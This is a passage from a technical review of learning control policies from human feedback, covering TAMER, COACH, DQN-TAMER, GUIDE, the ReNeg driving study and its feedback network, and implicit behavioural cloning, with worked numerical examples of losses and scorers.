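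COACH learned five behaviours on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. To account for the trainer's reaction time, COACH applied each score to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. That number depends on the task and the trainer. The robot version used six steps, or 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to deep networks, used one step, which lasted just over a second.

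*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* found that COACH wrongly ignores the discount factor. In the left-or-right example with a discount factor of 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH would compare 14 with 10 and go left. The paper's corrected version, E-COACH, gives less weight to later updates within an episode. The paper offers proofs that E-COACH converges for all three kinds of score.

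Because COACH has no model of the trainer's scores, it stops learning when the trainer stops scoring and cannot rank actions that the program hasn't tried.

### Preferences as advantages

The same question arises for models trained on comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the video clip with the higher total reward, but a person might instead prefer the clip with the better decisions. In the left-or-right example, someone who compares one-step clips by reward would choose right, while someone who compares them by the quality of the decision would choose left.

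Suppose a person of the second kind prefers left about 95% of the time. Fitting Christiano and colleagues' formula to these choices gives left a number about 3 higher than right. This matches the gap between the two actions' optimal advantages, which compare each action with the best available one and are 0 for left and −3 for right. Knox and others pointed out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023) that preference learning intended to find a reward function may produce an approximate optimal advantage function instead.

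If the network's outputs already account for an action's future consequences, the program should take the action with the highest output. Using the outputs as rewards is riskier, because comparisons between clips of equal length determine only the differences between the actions' outputs. For two actions, outputs of 2 and −1 fit the person's choices as well as 0 and −3. Both pairs give the same top-scoring action, but with the first pair, a program that maximises total reward would gain 2 for each step it added to the task.

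### Adding the environment's reward

A program doesn't have to rely entirely on the trainer's foresight if the task also supplies a reward. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, trained two networks separately. One was Deep TAMER's model of the trainer, H, and the other was a Q-function trained on the environment's reward by DQN (deep Q-network), a widely used algorithm. The program took the action with the highest value of

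α_q × Q(s, a) + α_h × H(s, a).

Both weights started at 1, and α_h shrank by a factor of 0.9999 at every step, so the trainer's influence faded.

Suppose a short-sighted trainer gives left −1 and right +1, while the Q-function has correctly learned values of 1.3 for left and 1.0 for right. At first α_h is 1, so the totals are 0.3 and 2.0, and the program goes right. It switches to left once α_h falls below 0.15, after about 19,000 steps, so a bad trainer can keep the program from taking the better action for a long time, but not permanently.

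Arakawa and colleagues used simulated trainers in two small games so that they could easily test many conditions. In one, the program had to find its way through an 8-by-8 maze. The trainer gave +1 when the program moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise, but this feedback sometimes came a step or two late or not at all. The trainer also ignored walls when measuring distance, so it punished detours that the program might need to make.

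The results are averages over 30 runs. Adding the trainer's scores to the environment's reward helped DQN when the scores arrived on time, but the benefit disappeared when they were late. Deep TAMER did particularly badly when scores were rare. When the trainer left after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the environment's reward and did best in both games.

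These results depend on how realistic the simulated trainers were. In a demonstration with a real person, a small robot car learned to get through a physical maze using the person's facial expressions, captured by a camera, as feedback. The program scored a happy expression as +1 and expressions such as anger or sadness as −1. The car learned even though the camera system got the sign wrong about 15% of the time.

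### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous, as with steering angles, a program cannot score every possible action to find the best one. ACTAMER, an actor-critic version of TAMER from the early 2010s, extended the method to continuous actions. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) built a continuous version of Deep TAMER to compare with their own method. Its feedback model takes the action as an input, and a separate policy network trains on a loss computed from that model.

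This replaces the search through a list but brings back the problem of slopes, because the trainer scores only the actions the policy takes.

### Taking over from the trainer

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports that trainers in several TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback at first and very little later. They may have become tired, or they may have seen less to comment on once the program had improved, as the advantage view predicts. In one earlier experiment, a program was designed to perform worse whenever its trainer's feedback dropped off. Trainers then gave more feedback, but the program ended up performing less well.

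Li and colleagues studied whether a camera could collect scores with less effort from the trainer. They had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, train a TAMER program to play a version of Super Mario. The program learned only from key presses, but the researchers also recorded the trainers' faces and then trained a network to predict the key presses from the recordings. Its predictions were more accurate for visitors who believed the program would use their expressions, apparently because these visitors exaggerated them. In a later simulation, a program learned from the predicted scores alone.

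Brain signals are another possible source of feedback. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes a characteristic electrical response that starts within about 0.3 seconds of a person noticing an error. The response requires no deliberate action, but a computer has to pick it out from a great deal of other brain activity.

GUIDE instead trains a model to take the trainer's place. For ten minutes, the trainer scores the program's behavior continuously by moving a mouse pointer up and down a scale. The program adds each score to the environment's reward and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, a second network learns by regression to predict the trainer's scores. One in five recorded episodes is set aside to check this network for overfitting. When the trainer leaves, this network supplies the scores and the program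 continues training.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested GUIDE with 50 adults who had no prior training in the tasks or the algorithms. Most earlier studies of real-time feedback had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers. The three tasks were a version of Bowling with continuous actions, a search for treasure in a maze, and a game of hide-and-seek against a program that moved by fixed rules. After each ten-minute session with a trainer, the agent trained for another ten minutes with the feedback model. With ten minutes of human feedback, GUIDE's success rate was, in the best case, 30% higher than that of the same reinforcement learning algorithm without a trainer.

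GUIDE drops TAMER's assumption that the trainer's scores already account for the future. It adds up the scores, so a trainer who does look ahead could in principle create a positive reward cycle. This is unlikely in the two maze tasks because each step gives a reward of −1 and success gives 10. If the trainer's scores run from −1 to 1, even constant praise only cancels the step penalty.

The substitute network gives each action in a given state a fixed score, whereas the trainers in the dog experiment varied theirs. If a trainer gives a manoeuvre 0.6 early on and 0.2 once the program has improved, the regression fits a score between the two, and the substitute keeps giving that outdated score.

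*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses the same handover by learning from preferences instead of regressing on the raw scores. Comparisons can remove this kind of drift. If the first manoeuvre's score falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and a second manoeuvre's falls from 0.4 to 0, the first is still better by 0.2 both times. The comparisons have to be between moments close together in time, because comparing the first manoeuvre's late score of 0.2 with the second's early score of 0.4 would wrongly rank the second higher.

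## 2019 to 2020: Two studies that compared the uses directly

In TAMER, COACH and GUIDE, the program acts while it learns, so it makes its early mistakes in the environment. On a real road, those mistakes could kill someone. Beck and colleagues instead had a person make the mistakes on purpose and collected every score before training began. They called the framework ReNeg because it performs regression with negative examples, which are actions the policy should avoid. On one set of recordings, they compared a feedback model with two simpler losses that use the scores directly. Beck's 2020 thesis tested similar methods on a synthetic problem with a known right answer in every state.

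### An hour of driving, much of it deliberately bad

The driving took place in a simulator built with the Unity game engine, and the networks received only the image from a front-facing camera. A person drove well for 20 minutes, all of which got a score of 1, and drove badly on purpose for another 40. For 20 of those 40 minutes, the driver swerved in a wave pattern, half the time on the right side of the road and half on the left. For the other 20, the driver moved to one side, straightened out, stayed there and then returned to the middle.

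The poor driving puts the car in states that good driving never reaches, such as close to the edge and pointing off the road, and it also shows the car recovering from them. The driver could keep the swerves mild and stay on the road, which an exploring program would not do. Behavioural cloning can't use such a recording unedited, because the policy would copy the swerves along with the recoveries. Deleting the bad actions wastes data, and replacing them with the right ones is hard for someone who only watches the car. With scores, the bad actions can stay in the training data, marked as bad.

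Beck and colleagues took a few frames from each second of driving and added a mirror image of every frame, with the steering angle reversed and the score unchanged. This gave them 17,918 images for training and 3,162 for validation.

### From a steering correction to a score

They first considered having the critic move a slider between −1 and 1, but the correct position would sometimes change abruptly. For example, if the car is heading off the road and the driver starts to turn back, the score should jump from very negative to slightly positive. They chose a steering wheel instead, and called this way of collecting scores Backseat Driver. While a recording played, the critic turned the wheel left or right to show which way the car should have steered further, by an amount that roughly matched the size of the error.

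Each correction c was then scaled by the largest correction in the data, so that it lay between −1 and 1. For a car steering at angle θ, the score was

- 1 − |c| if c has the same direction as θ, or if |c| is at most ε
- −|c| otherwise.

The tolerance ε was 5 degrees divided by the maximum steering angle. The maximum in Unity was 50 degrees, so ε was 0.1.

Suppose the car steers right at 0.4. If the critic's correction is +0.2, the car is turning in the correct direction but not enough, and the score is 0.8. If the correction is −0.2, the car is turning too far, and the score is −0.2. The two errors are the same size, but the scores differ by 1. Beck and colleagues wanted a weak turn in the correct direction to count as good, because a slow return to the middle of the road is much better than steering off it.

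The rule produces a cliff in the scores wherever the direction of the error changes. Take the toy steering problem, where the best angle is 0.3, and assume that the critic's corrections are exact and on the same scale as the steering:

| Steering angle | Correction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| 0.01 | +0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.41 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

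Moving the wheel by 0.02 around the centre changes the score by 1.02, and moving it from 0.40 to 0.41 changes the score by nearly the same amount. A neural network tends to smooth over such jumps, so its slopes near them are unreliable. Even a perfect copy of the scores would sometimes rank actions badly. For example, it would rank 0.05, with a score of 0.75, above 0.41, although 0.41 is much closer to the best angle.

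### Losses that push away from bad actions

The simplest way to use the scores needs no feedback model. If θ is the recorded angle, θ̂ is the policy's angle and f is the score, the *scalar loss* is

f (θ − θ̂)².

A positive score pulls the policy towards the recorded angle, a negative score pushes it away, and the size of the score sets the strength. When every score is 1, the loss is the ordinary cloning loss. Beck and colleagues interpret the size of the score as certainty. Squared error is the right loss if the recorded angles scatter around the correct one in a bell curve with variance σ², and each squared error has a weight of 1/(2σ²). If the score is read as this weight, a score of 1 corresponds to a variance of 0.5, and a score of 0.5 to a variance of 1. A negative score can't be interpreted this way because a variance can't be negative.

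Thresholding replaces every score in the scalar loss with 1 or −1 according to its sign, and a parameter α multiplies the negative scores. With thresholding on and α set to 0, the loss reduces to cloning every action with a positive score.

Negative examples cause trouble because the push has no natural end. Suppose one state has a good example at 0.3, with a score of 1, and a bad example at −0.2. The best steering angle under the scalar loss depends on how bad the second score is:

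| Score of the bad example | Angle with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.425 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 |
| −0.9 | 4.8 |
| −1 | None: the loss keeps falling as the angle increases |

At −1 the two squared terms cancel, leaving a loss of 0.05 − θ̂, which has no minimum. If the bad example has more weight than the good one, the loss falls without limit in both directions. The policy network in ReNeg ended in a function that kept its output between −1 and 1, so in practice minimizing such a loss means turning the wheel as far as it will go. Many states in the recordings have only one example, because a camera image rarely recurs exactly. If that example is bad, only the examples in similar states keep the policy from steering to the limit.

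The push can also be in the wrong direction, because the scalar loss doesn't use the direction of the critic's correction. Suppose the car steered at 0.4, the critic's correction was −0.2, and the policy now steers at 0.5. The corrected angle is 0.2, but the scalar loss pushes the policy away from 0.4, so it steers further right.

The scalar loss has the same form as the REINFORCE update for a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution. But a REINFORCE policy chooses the actions it trains on, so it rarely samples a bad action again once it has moved away from it, while ReNeg trains on the same bad examples in every pass through the data. The sign of the score also matters more in ReNeg. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would leave the average REINFORCE update unchanged, but in ReNeg it would make training move the policy away from actions scored between 0 and 0.5 instead of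 toward them.

Huo, Wang and colleagues later proved the general version of this result in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026). When a policy draws its actions from a bell curve of fixed width and trains on reused data, it has a stable resting point only if the positive examples have more total weight than the negative ones. Each reuse of a negative example pushes the policy further from it, and the greater distance makes the next push stronger.

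Training language models on stored responses causes a similar problem. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, point out that training can improve its objective without limit by driving the probability of a single bad response towards zero. They multiply the weight of each bad response by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the data was collected, capped at 1, so a bad response that the model has stopped producing has almost no influence. Beck and colleagues had considered weighting examples by probability but rejected it because it would also weaken the influence of good examples far from the policy's current action. Le Roux and colleagues avoid this by leaving the weights of good responses unchanged.

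Beck and colleagues tried to limit the push with an *exponential loss*,

|θ − θ̂|^(2f).

For a bad example, the exponential loss is infinite when the policy copies the action exactly and falls towards zero as the distance grows. In the example with scores of 1 and −1, the exponential loss has a minimum at about 0.95, whereas the scalar loss had none. But when examples are good, the exponential loss can pull the policy harder towards one with a lower score. At a distance of 0.1, an example with a score of 1 has a loss of 0.01 and a slope of 0.2. An example with a score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.1 and a slope of 1, so it pulls five times as hard.

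They also proposed two more losses but did not test them. One, f|θ − θ̂|, uses the plain distance, so the push stays the same size however far away the policy is. For a single state, its minimum always lies among the good examples if these have more total weight than the bad ones.

### The feedback network and its three uses

The third method trained a feedback model, which Beck and colleagues called FNet, to predict the score from the image and the steering angle. FNet avoids the runaway push because it is trained to predict a bad score like any other value. Ten more copies of an action with a score of −1 would add ten more pushes under the scalar loss, but they only bring FNet's prediction closer to −1.

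The steering can still end up at an extreme. A straight line through a score of −1 at a steering value of −0.2 and a score of 1 at 0.3 has a slope of 4, so it gives the highest score to turning fully right. FNet needs a label beyond 0.3 to learn that the score falls again. It also needs a range of scores. Beck and colleagues note that it can't reproduce behavioural cloning from positive examples alone if they all have the same score.

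The FNet paper describes three uses for a trained FNet: as a policy loss, as an action scorer, and for gradient search each time the car has to act. It describes the search as computationally demanding, and its tests used FNet as an action scorer.

They argued that choosing at run time is more efficient, presumably because there is no second network to train, and that it "does not depend on the training distribution", so covariate shift should not arise.

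The second reason is only partly right. A policy trained through FNet learns its actions on the training images, so on a new image it has to extrapolate, and it may produce a poor angle even if FNet would have scored that angle correctly. Choosing the angle at run time removes this source of error. But FNet is a trained network too, and its scores on an unfamiliar image are also extrapolations. As *SMAC* (2026) notes for Q-functions, a scorer has to be accurate wherever the policy uses it.

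Scoring a list of candidates may even make the mismatch worse. In a frame of good driving on a straight road, the driver steered at about 0 and got a score of 1. The list also contains hard left and hard right, which nobody tried in that situation. FNet has to score every candidate, and one large overestimate is enough to steer the car off the road. If ReNeg reduces covariate shift, it does so because the recordings include deliberately poor driving, which helps every method trained on them.

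### What the driving tests showed

Beck and colleagues measured how long each model drove before the car crashed or all four tyres left the road. In the first comparison, each model drove eight times with the default settings, except that the exponential loss needed a small α of 0.1 to converge. The model trained with the scalar loss did best, but it lasted only about 6 seconds on average, so every model drove badly at this stage.

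They then tuned only the scalar loss. Thresholding the scores raised its average to about 30 seconds. A higher learning rate without thresholding did at least as well, which suggests the default rate had been too low. Setting α to 0, so that training ignored the bad examples, gave much shorter drives. The bad examples were therefore useful despite the runaway problem. The scoring rule may have helped, because a small correction of 0.2 produces either a strong pull of 0.8 or a weak push of 0.2.

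The final comparison used three training runs each for the scalar-loss policy and a cloning policy, at the best learning rate found, and each trained policy drove eight times. The scalar-loss policy lasted more than 1.5 times as long as the cloning policy and varied much less between training runs. The cloning policy had thresholding on and α at 0, so it copied every action with a positive score and treated a score of 0.1 the same as a score of 1. Part of the scalar loss's advantage may come from weighting those actions by their scores.

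FNet did worse than the scalar loss, but it drove only in the first comparison. The scalar loss improved at least fivefold after that, mostly through tuning, and nobody tuned FNet in the same way. The experiment also tested FNet only as an action scorer, not as a policy loss or for gradient search, so the poor result could be due to either the feedback model or the way it was used.

### Scoring the road instead of the steering

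The angles that FNet chose gave Beck and colleagues a clue to what went wrong. FNet seemed to predict the score mainly from the state and to make little use of the steering angle. They thought this made sense, because nearly all the scores in a bad state are bad, except in the split second when the driver makes the correct turn.

A simple model shows why this ruins an action scorer. Write the score as

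F(s, a) = g(s) + h(s, a),

where g(s) is the typical score in a state and h(s, a) is the difference the action makes. Suppose that over the recordings g has a standard deviation of 0.5, h has one of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. Their variances are 0.25 and 0.01, so the action explains 0.01/0.26, or about 4%, of the variation in scores. A network that learned g perfectly and ignored the steering would explain the other 96%. Its average squared error would be only 0.01, and by the usual measures of a regression it would look excellent.

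But the car has to choose between actions in one state. For two actions a₁ and a₂,

F(s, a₁) − F(s, a₂) = [g(s) + h(s, a₁)] − [g(s) + h(s, a₂)] = h(s, a₁) − h(s, a₂).

The state's contribution cancels when angles are compared. The network that explains 96% of the variation gives every angle the same score, so its choice is arbitrary. If its scores have small random errors, those errors determine the choice. For instance, if two angles have true scores of 0.9 and 0.7 and the network predicts 0.79 and 0.82, it picks the worse angle.

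Using FNet differently would not have avoided this problem. The slope of F with respect to the action is the slope of h, since g doesn't change with the action. Policy training and gradient search both follow that slope, so both depend on the same neglected 4%.

In ReNeg, the steering angle should have mattered a lot, because the scoring rule can change a score by 1 for a tiny change of angle. It mattered little in the recordings because the driver's actions were correlated with the states. When the car was beside the edge, the driver was usually keeping it there, and the score was low. A network can learn to give low scores beside the edge without using the angle. FNet's design may have made the angle easier to ignore. Its image layers came from Inception v3, a network already trained to recognise objects, and the angle was added at a later layer as one number alongside at least a hundred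 image features.

The imbalance is also common in Q-functions. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that in the Atari game Seaquest the average state was worth about 15, while the best action was worth about 0.04 more than the second best. A little noise in training could therefore reorder the actions. The paper's network has separate parts for the value of the state and the advantage of each action.

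More frequent decisions make the imbalance worse when the score is a long-run value. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that a single action's effect on the Q-function shrinks roughly in proportion to the time between decisions. In the model above, deciding twice as often would halve the standard deviation of h to 0.05 and reduce the action's share of the variation from 4% to 1%. Backseat Driver scores measure the size of a correction and don't shrink this way, so the recordings are the more likely cause of the imbalance in ReNeg.

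### Measuring a scorer within one state

A test of an action scorer should therefore compare actions taken in the same state. *CaPtain* (2026), a method for training robots that act by writing code, reports how well a critic predicts whether an attempt will succeed. Across all attempts, the critic scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 97.0% of the time. When both attempts began in the same state, the figure was 90.4%, because part of the critic's apparent skill came from telling easy starting positions from hard ones.

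*Mulligan* (2026) gives the same warning for robots that score several proposed actions and take the best. The robot had never carried out the alternative proposals, so their labels came from the recorded attempts, and a critic could do well on those labels just by recognising easy states. Different offline tests ranked different critics best. When three of the critics were used to choose the robot's actions, it succeeded in 36 of 50 trials with each.

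*Mulligan* had no true outcomes for the alternatives, but a simulator can supply them. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a policy proposed four actions at every step, a copy of the environment carried out each one, and a critic valued the resulting states. The researchers also estimated the true chance of success after each action by continuing from it three times. The critic correctly ranked only 57% of the 195 pairs of actions whose estimated chances differed, not far above guessing. Its values for the two actions in a pair typically differed by 0.008.

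Even so, choosing by the critic's values raised the success rate to 70.4%, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote among the four proposals. The critic was more reliable when its values were further apart, ranking 71% of pairs correctly in the quarter with the largest gaps. It also correctly ranked 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action always succeeded and the other always failed. A scorer can therefore be useful even if it does little better than guessing on close calls, as long as it gets the few decisive choices right. FNet's short drives suggest that it got even those choices wrong.

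Recording more than one action per state when collecting new data can make the action matter. *RetraQ* (2026) replays an attempt to a chosen point, tries a different short sequence of actions from there, and records whether the attempt succeeds. It pairs a success with a failure only if both started from the same point, since otherwise the comparison would mix the effects of the state and the action. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) gets its pairs from a person who takes over when the program is about to act badly. It assigns a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action the program intended in the same state.

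Backseat Driver could have supplied such pairs from its existing recordings. If the car steered at 0.4 and the critic's correction was −0.2, the recording implies a bad score at 0.4 and a good one near 0.2, once the correction is converted back to the steering scale. Beck and colleagues used only the bad score at 0.4.

### A synthetic problem with a known answer

*Human-Actor Human-Critic* (Beck, 2020) made fuller use of the corrections. As in ReNeg, one person acts and another gives feedback, but the thesis separates two cases. The learner receives the whole correction, such as −0.2, in the directed case, but only its size, 0.2, in the undirected case. If the action is 0.4 and the correction is −0.2, a directed method can calculate the target, 0.2, and learn it by ordinary cloning. An undirected method can only narrow the target to somewhere near 0.2 or 0.6.

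In the test problem, the state was a single number drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, and the right action was its cosine. The recorded actions were random numbers between −1 and 1, unrelated to the state. This avoided the main weakness of the driving data, because no model could predict the size of the correction well without using the action.

Beck simulated three critics. The perfect critic gave the exact correction. The noisy critic made random errors that grew with the distance between the recorded action and the right one. The biased critic always erred in the same direction, by 0.4 times that distance.

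The new FNet predicted the size of the correction instead of a score. It divided the action range into 100 bins and chose the bin with the smallest predicted correction. Each bin was 0.02 wide, so binning alone could change the action by at most about 0.01.

Its main competitors were *margin methods*, which allow the policy some slack around each example. For the action of 0.4 with a correction of size 0.2 and 10% uncertainty, the undirected version has zero loss if the policy's action is between 0.18 and 0.22 away from 0.4 on either side. The correct side has to be inferred from examples in nearby states. The directed version allows slack around the target of 0.2, with more slack for larger corrections because a critic is less precise about large errors.

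Beck trained each method on 50, 100 and 150 examples, with five random starts, and measured the squared distance between the learned actions and the cosine curve. The margin methods did best in both cases. FNet performed about as well as comparable undirected methods but worse than every directed one.

The biased critic helps to show what held FNet back. Suppose the right action is 0.2 and the recorded actions are −0.3 and 0.7, each 0.5 away. The critic's corrections, +0.7 and −0.3, both lead to 0.4, so a directed method that clones the corrected actions learns 0.4 instead of 0.2. But the size of the correction still falls to zero only at 0.2, so an FNet that had learned the sizes perfectly would choose the right action. The same is true of the noisy critic, whose errors also vanish at the right action.

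FNet's problem was therefore more likely a shortage of examples than the quality of the feedback. It had at most 150 examples from which to learn how the correction varies with both the state and the action, whereas the other methods learned only the right action for each state. The margin methods also had built in the assumption that the feedback was a distance between actions, which FNet had to learn. This favours them on problems where that assumption holds, but Beck acknowledges that in other problems a very good action can be very close to a very bad one.

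Beck also tried the methods on an hour of simulated driving collected as in the ReNeg study, and called the results inconclusive. Nobody knew the right steering angle for each frame, so Beck checked the models against the recorded corrections. One check used only the frames with small corrections, which should be the most accurate, but most of these came from ordinary good driving, so they barely tested recovery. The other used all the frames. FNet did far worse than every other method on both. Beck suggests that the feedback may be too noisy, or too hard to model without more data. FNet did reasonably well on the cosine problem, where actions and states were unrelated, which is consistent with it having learned to score the state on the driving data. But the camera images or the human critic in the driving data could also explain the difference. None of these models drove a car in the thesis,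 so the results don't show how well they would have stayed on the road.

### A feedback model as both scorer and loss

Neither study trained a policy through FNet. *APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) did compare the two uses, on a wheeled robot that had to get through crowded spaces. The robot had a conventional navigation program with eight adjustable settings, such as its top speed and how far it stayed from obstacles. Here an action is a choice of settings, and a feedback model F predicts how a person would rate the robot's driving with those settings in its current surroundings.

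In one version, the robot scored seven preset groups of settings and used the one with the highest score. In the other, a policy could choose any values within a range. It was trained on the loss −F plus a term that rewards variety in its choices. Both versions learned from 2.5 million simulated ratings in 250 virtual environments, and Wang and colleagues tested them in 50 new ones. The ratings came from a formula based on the robot's speed towards its next goal, and were sometimes rounded to a few levels.

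The two versions performed about equally well when the ratings had only a few levels, but the policy trained through F did much better when the ratings were continuous. Both beat the navigation program's default settings, so a feedback model can work in either role. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the role, though, because the policy could choose settings that were not on the list of seven. Wang and colleagues attribute its advantage to that freedom.

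The robot also tried varied settings while it learned, so F received ratings for different actions in similar surroundings, while FNet had only the fixed recordings of one driver. *APPLE* therefore does not show how well a policy trained through F would perform in the case Beck and colleagues cared about, where the machine is not allowed to explore.

On a physical robot, Wang and colleagues tested only the version that chose from the list. One of them followed the robot for about 30 minutes and pressed a button when it drove badly, and every moment without a press counted as good. The robot then took 75 seconds on average to finish the obstacle course, compared with 143 seconds on the default settings. An earlier method, which chose from the same list by how closely the surroundings resembled those in a person's demonstrations, took 80 seconds. With five runs per method, the difference between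 75 and 80 seconds may be due to chance.

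## 2019 to 2026: Why uniformly positive feedback cannot reproduce behavioural cloning

Most recordings of people driving cars or operating robots show the job done properly. Beck and colleagues noted that a feedback model trained only on such recordings, with every action scored 1, cannot match behavioural cloning. They did not explain why, but the argument is short.

When every score is 1, training minimises

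Σᵢ (F(sᵢ, aᵢ) − 1)².

The constant function F = 1 brings this error to zero, but its slope with respect to the action is zero everywhere. A policy trained through it never changes, because the chain rule multiplies every update by that slope. An action scorer gives every candidate the same score, and gradient-based action search stays where it started. If F is the reward in reinforcement learning, every step yields 1 whatever the policy does, so the policy can increase its total reward only by making the task last longer.

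Labels that are all 0.7 or all −1 have the same effect as labels that are all 1, and so do labels that vary with the state but not with the action. More recordings don't help, because the constant function fits any number of them equally well. It also has zero error on held-out recordings, so the usual check would not reveal the problem.

Many other functions fit just as well. Suppose that in the toy steering problem the driver always steers at 0.3 and always gets a score of 1. Each function below has zero training error:

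| Function | Slope at a = 0 | Choice from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| F = 1 | 0 | All tie |
| F = 1 − (a − 0.3)² | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| F = 1 + (a − 0.3)² | −0.6 | −1 |
| F = 1 + (a − 0.3) | 1 | 1 |
| F = 1 − (a − 0.3) | −1 | −1 |

The second row is the true score curve, but nothing in the recordings favours it. The function a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendencies that come from its design, random initial weights and training procedure. Two networks trained on the same recordings from different initial weights could steer in opposite directions.

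FNet, the feedback model from the driving study, ended in a tanh function, which keeps its output between −1 and 1. No action can therefore score above 1, which excludes the last three rows of the table but still allows the constant. Tanh also multiplies the slope by 1 − F², which is about 0.02 when the prediction is 0.99 and shrinks towards zero as the fit improves.

### What the cloning loss assumes

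The scalar loss from the driving study still works with uniform labels, because it becomes the cloning loss. If the driver always steers at 0.3, the recordings don't show that 0.2 is better than −1. The engineer supplied that information by choosing a loss that grows with distance from the recorded action. This assumption is usually reasonable for steering, but it can be badly wrong. If half the drivers pass an obstacle at −0.5 and half at 0.5, the angle with the lowest squared error is 0, which steers the car into the obstacle. A feedback model has no built-in assumption about nearby actions, so it has to learn from the labels how the score falls as actions move away from a good one, which it can't do when every label is the same.

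A feedback model can still outperform a clone when the labels vary. Suppose drivers in the toy state steered at −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 and received accurate scores of 0.75, 0.96 and 0.99. Cloning all three gives their average, 0.033, which scores 0.93. If F has to be a quadratic curve, the three scores determine it, and its peak is at 0.3, a better angle than any driver chose. The quadratic is the most favourable case, because a neural network could fit the same points in other ways and would have to extrapolate to find the peak.

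Recordings of good driving could not have replaced FNet's graded and negative scores, because a method that learns from good examples alone needs some other source of contrast between actions. This argument doesn't explain FNet's short drives, since FNet had those scores to learn from.

### Treating the other actions as negatives

One source of contrast is the set of actions the driver did not take. Suppose the only choices are left, straight and right. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, turns the three scores into probabilities,

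p(a) = exp(F(s, a)) / [exp(F(s, left)) + exp(F(s, straight)) + exp(F(s, right))],

and minimises −log p of the recorded action. If all three scores are 1, each action has a probability of 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. When the recorded action is right, the slope of the loss is −2/3 for the score of right and 1/3 for each of the others. A step of size 1 therefore changes the scores to 0.67, 0.67 and 1.67, which raises the probability of going right to 0.58. The flat function is no longer the best fit.

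With ten recordings of the same state, training settles on the probabilities that match the driver's frequencies:

| Action | Times taken | Label in the regression | Trained score, with left set to 0 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Straight | 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| Right | 7 | 1 | 1.95 | 0.7 |

This is exactly behavioural cloning for discrete actions. The network still takes in a state and an action and outputs a score, so the failure with uniform labels comes from the regression objective, not the form of the network. However, the score now measures how often the driver takes an action, so an equally good but less common manoeuvre gets a lower score.

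A steering angle has infinitely many alternatives, so the sum in the denominator has to be estimated. Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, did this with random samples. Their network gives each action an energy, E, which is low for good actions, so −E plays the part of F. For each recorded action a, training draws a set of counter-examples ãⱼ from the allowed range and minimises

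−log { exp(−E(s, a)) / [exp(−E(s, a)) + Σⱼ exp(−E(s, ãⱼ))] }.

With two counter-examples and a flat E, the loss is 1.10, the same as in the case with three actions. At run time, the program searches for the action with the lowest energy. Florence and colleagues call this an implicit policy, whereas an explicit policy outputs the action directly.

They trained both kinds on the same demonstrations, collected by people operating a robot arm remotely. Each figure is an average over 60 trials, and the last two tasks gave partial credit:

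| Task on the real robot | Implicit policy | Explicit policy, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Push a red block, then a green one, into assigned places | 85.0% | 35.0% |
| Push both blocks into either place, in any order | 88.3% | 55.0% |
| Insert a block with 1 mm of tolerance | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| Sort four blue blocks from four yellow ones | 48.3% | 19.6% |

The likely reason is that good behaviour often changes abruptly. An explicit network is a continuous function, so between a state where the arm should push left and one where it should push right, it passes through every angle in between. An implicit policy picks the action at the lowest point of an energy curve, and that point can jump from one action to another while the curve changes smoothly. To isolate this effect, Florence and colleagues used a simple simulated task in which a particle had to switch abruptly from one goal to another.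 With 2,000 demonstrations, implicit policies succeeded 95% of the time with up to 16 action dimensions, while explicit policies reached that rate only with up to 8.

The implicit policy did better on only four of seven standard simulated tasks with human demonstrations, and worse on the other three. Training only on the half of the demonstrations with the highest total reward improved it on five of the seven, so a coarse grade added information that the demonstrations alone did not provide. Implicit policies also take more computation to train and run.

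Training with sampled counter-examples also falsely assumes that every action other than the recorded one is wrong. If the recorded angle is 0.3, then 0.31 can serve as a counter-example just as −0.8 can, although 0.31 is nearly as good as the recorded angle. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can penalise valid actions and produce a narrow dip in the energy around each recorded action, including mistaken ones.

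### Ranking demonstrations above noisier behaviour

An engineer can deliberately produce worse behaviour instead of treating every other action as a negative. D-REX, a method from 2019, first clones the demonstrations and then runs the clone with increasing amounts of random noise in its actions. It assumes that more noise means worse performance, so it can rank the runs by noise level without a person judging them. It then fits a reward network to the rankings with the same kind of formula that Christiano and colleagues used for human comparisons, and trains a policy on that reward with reinforcement learning.

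In the toy problem the assumption holds on average. Noise with standard deviation σ around an angle of 0.3 gives an average score of 1 − σ², which is 0.99 for a σ of 0.1 and 0.75 for 0.5. The assumption holds even if the clone steers straight ahead, where the averages are 0.90 and 0.66. But the noise then spreads evenly to both sides of 0, and nothing in the rankings moves the reward network's peak away from 0. The policy would learn to steer at 0, as the clone already does. To improve on the clone, the reward network has to find something that separates the less noisy runs from the noisier ones and that a policy can do more of, such as making faster progress.

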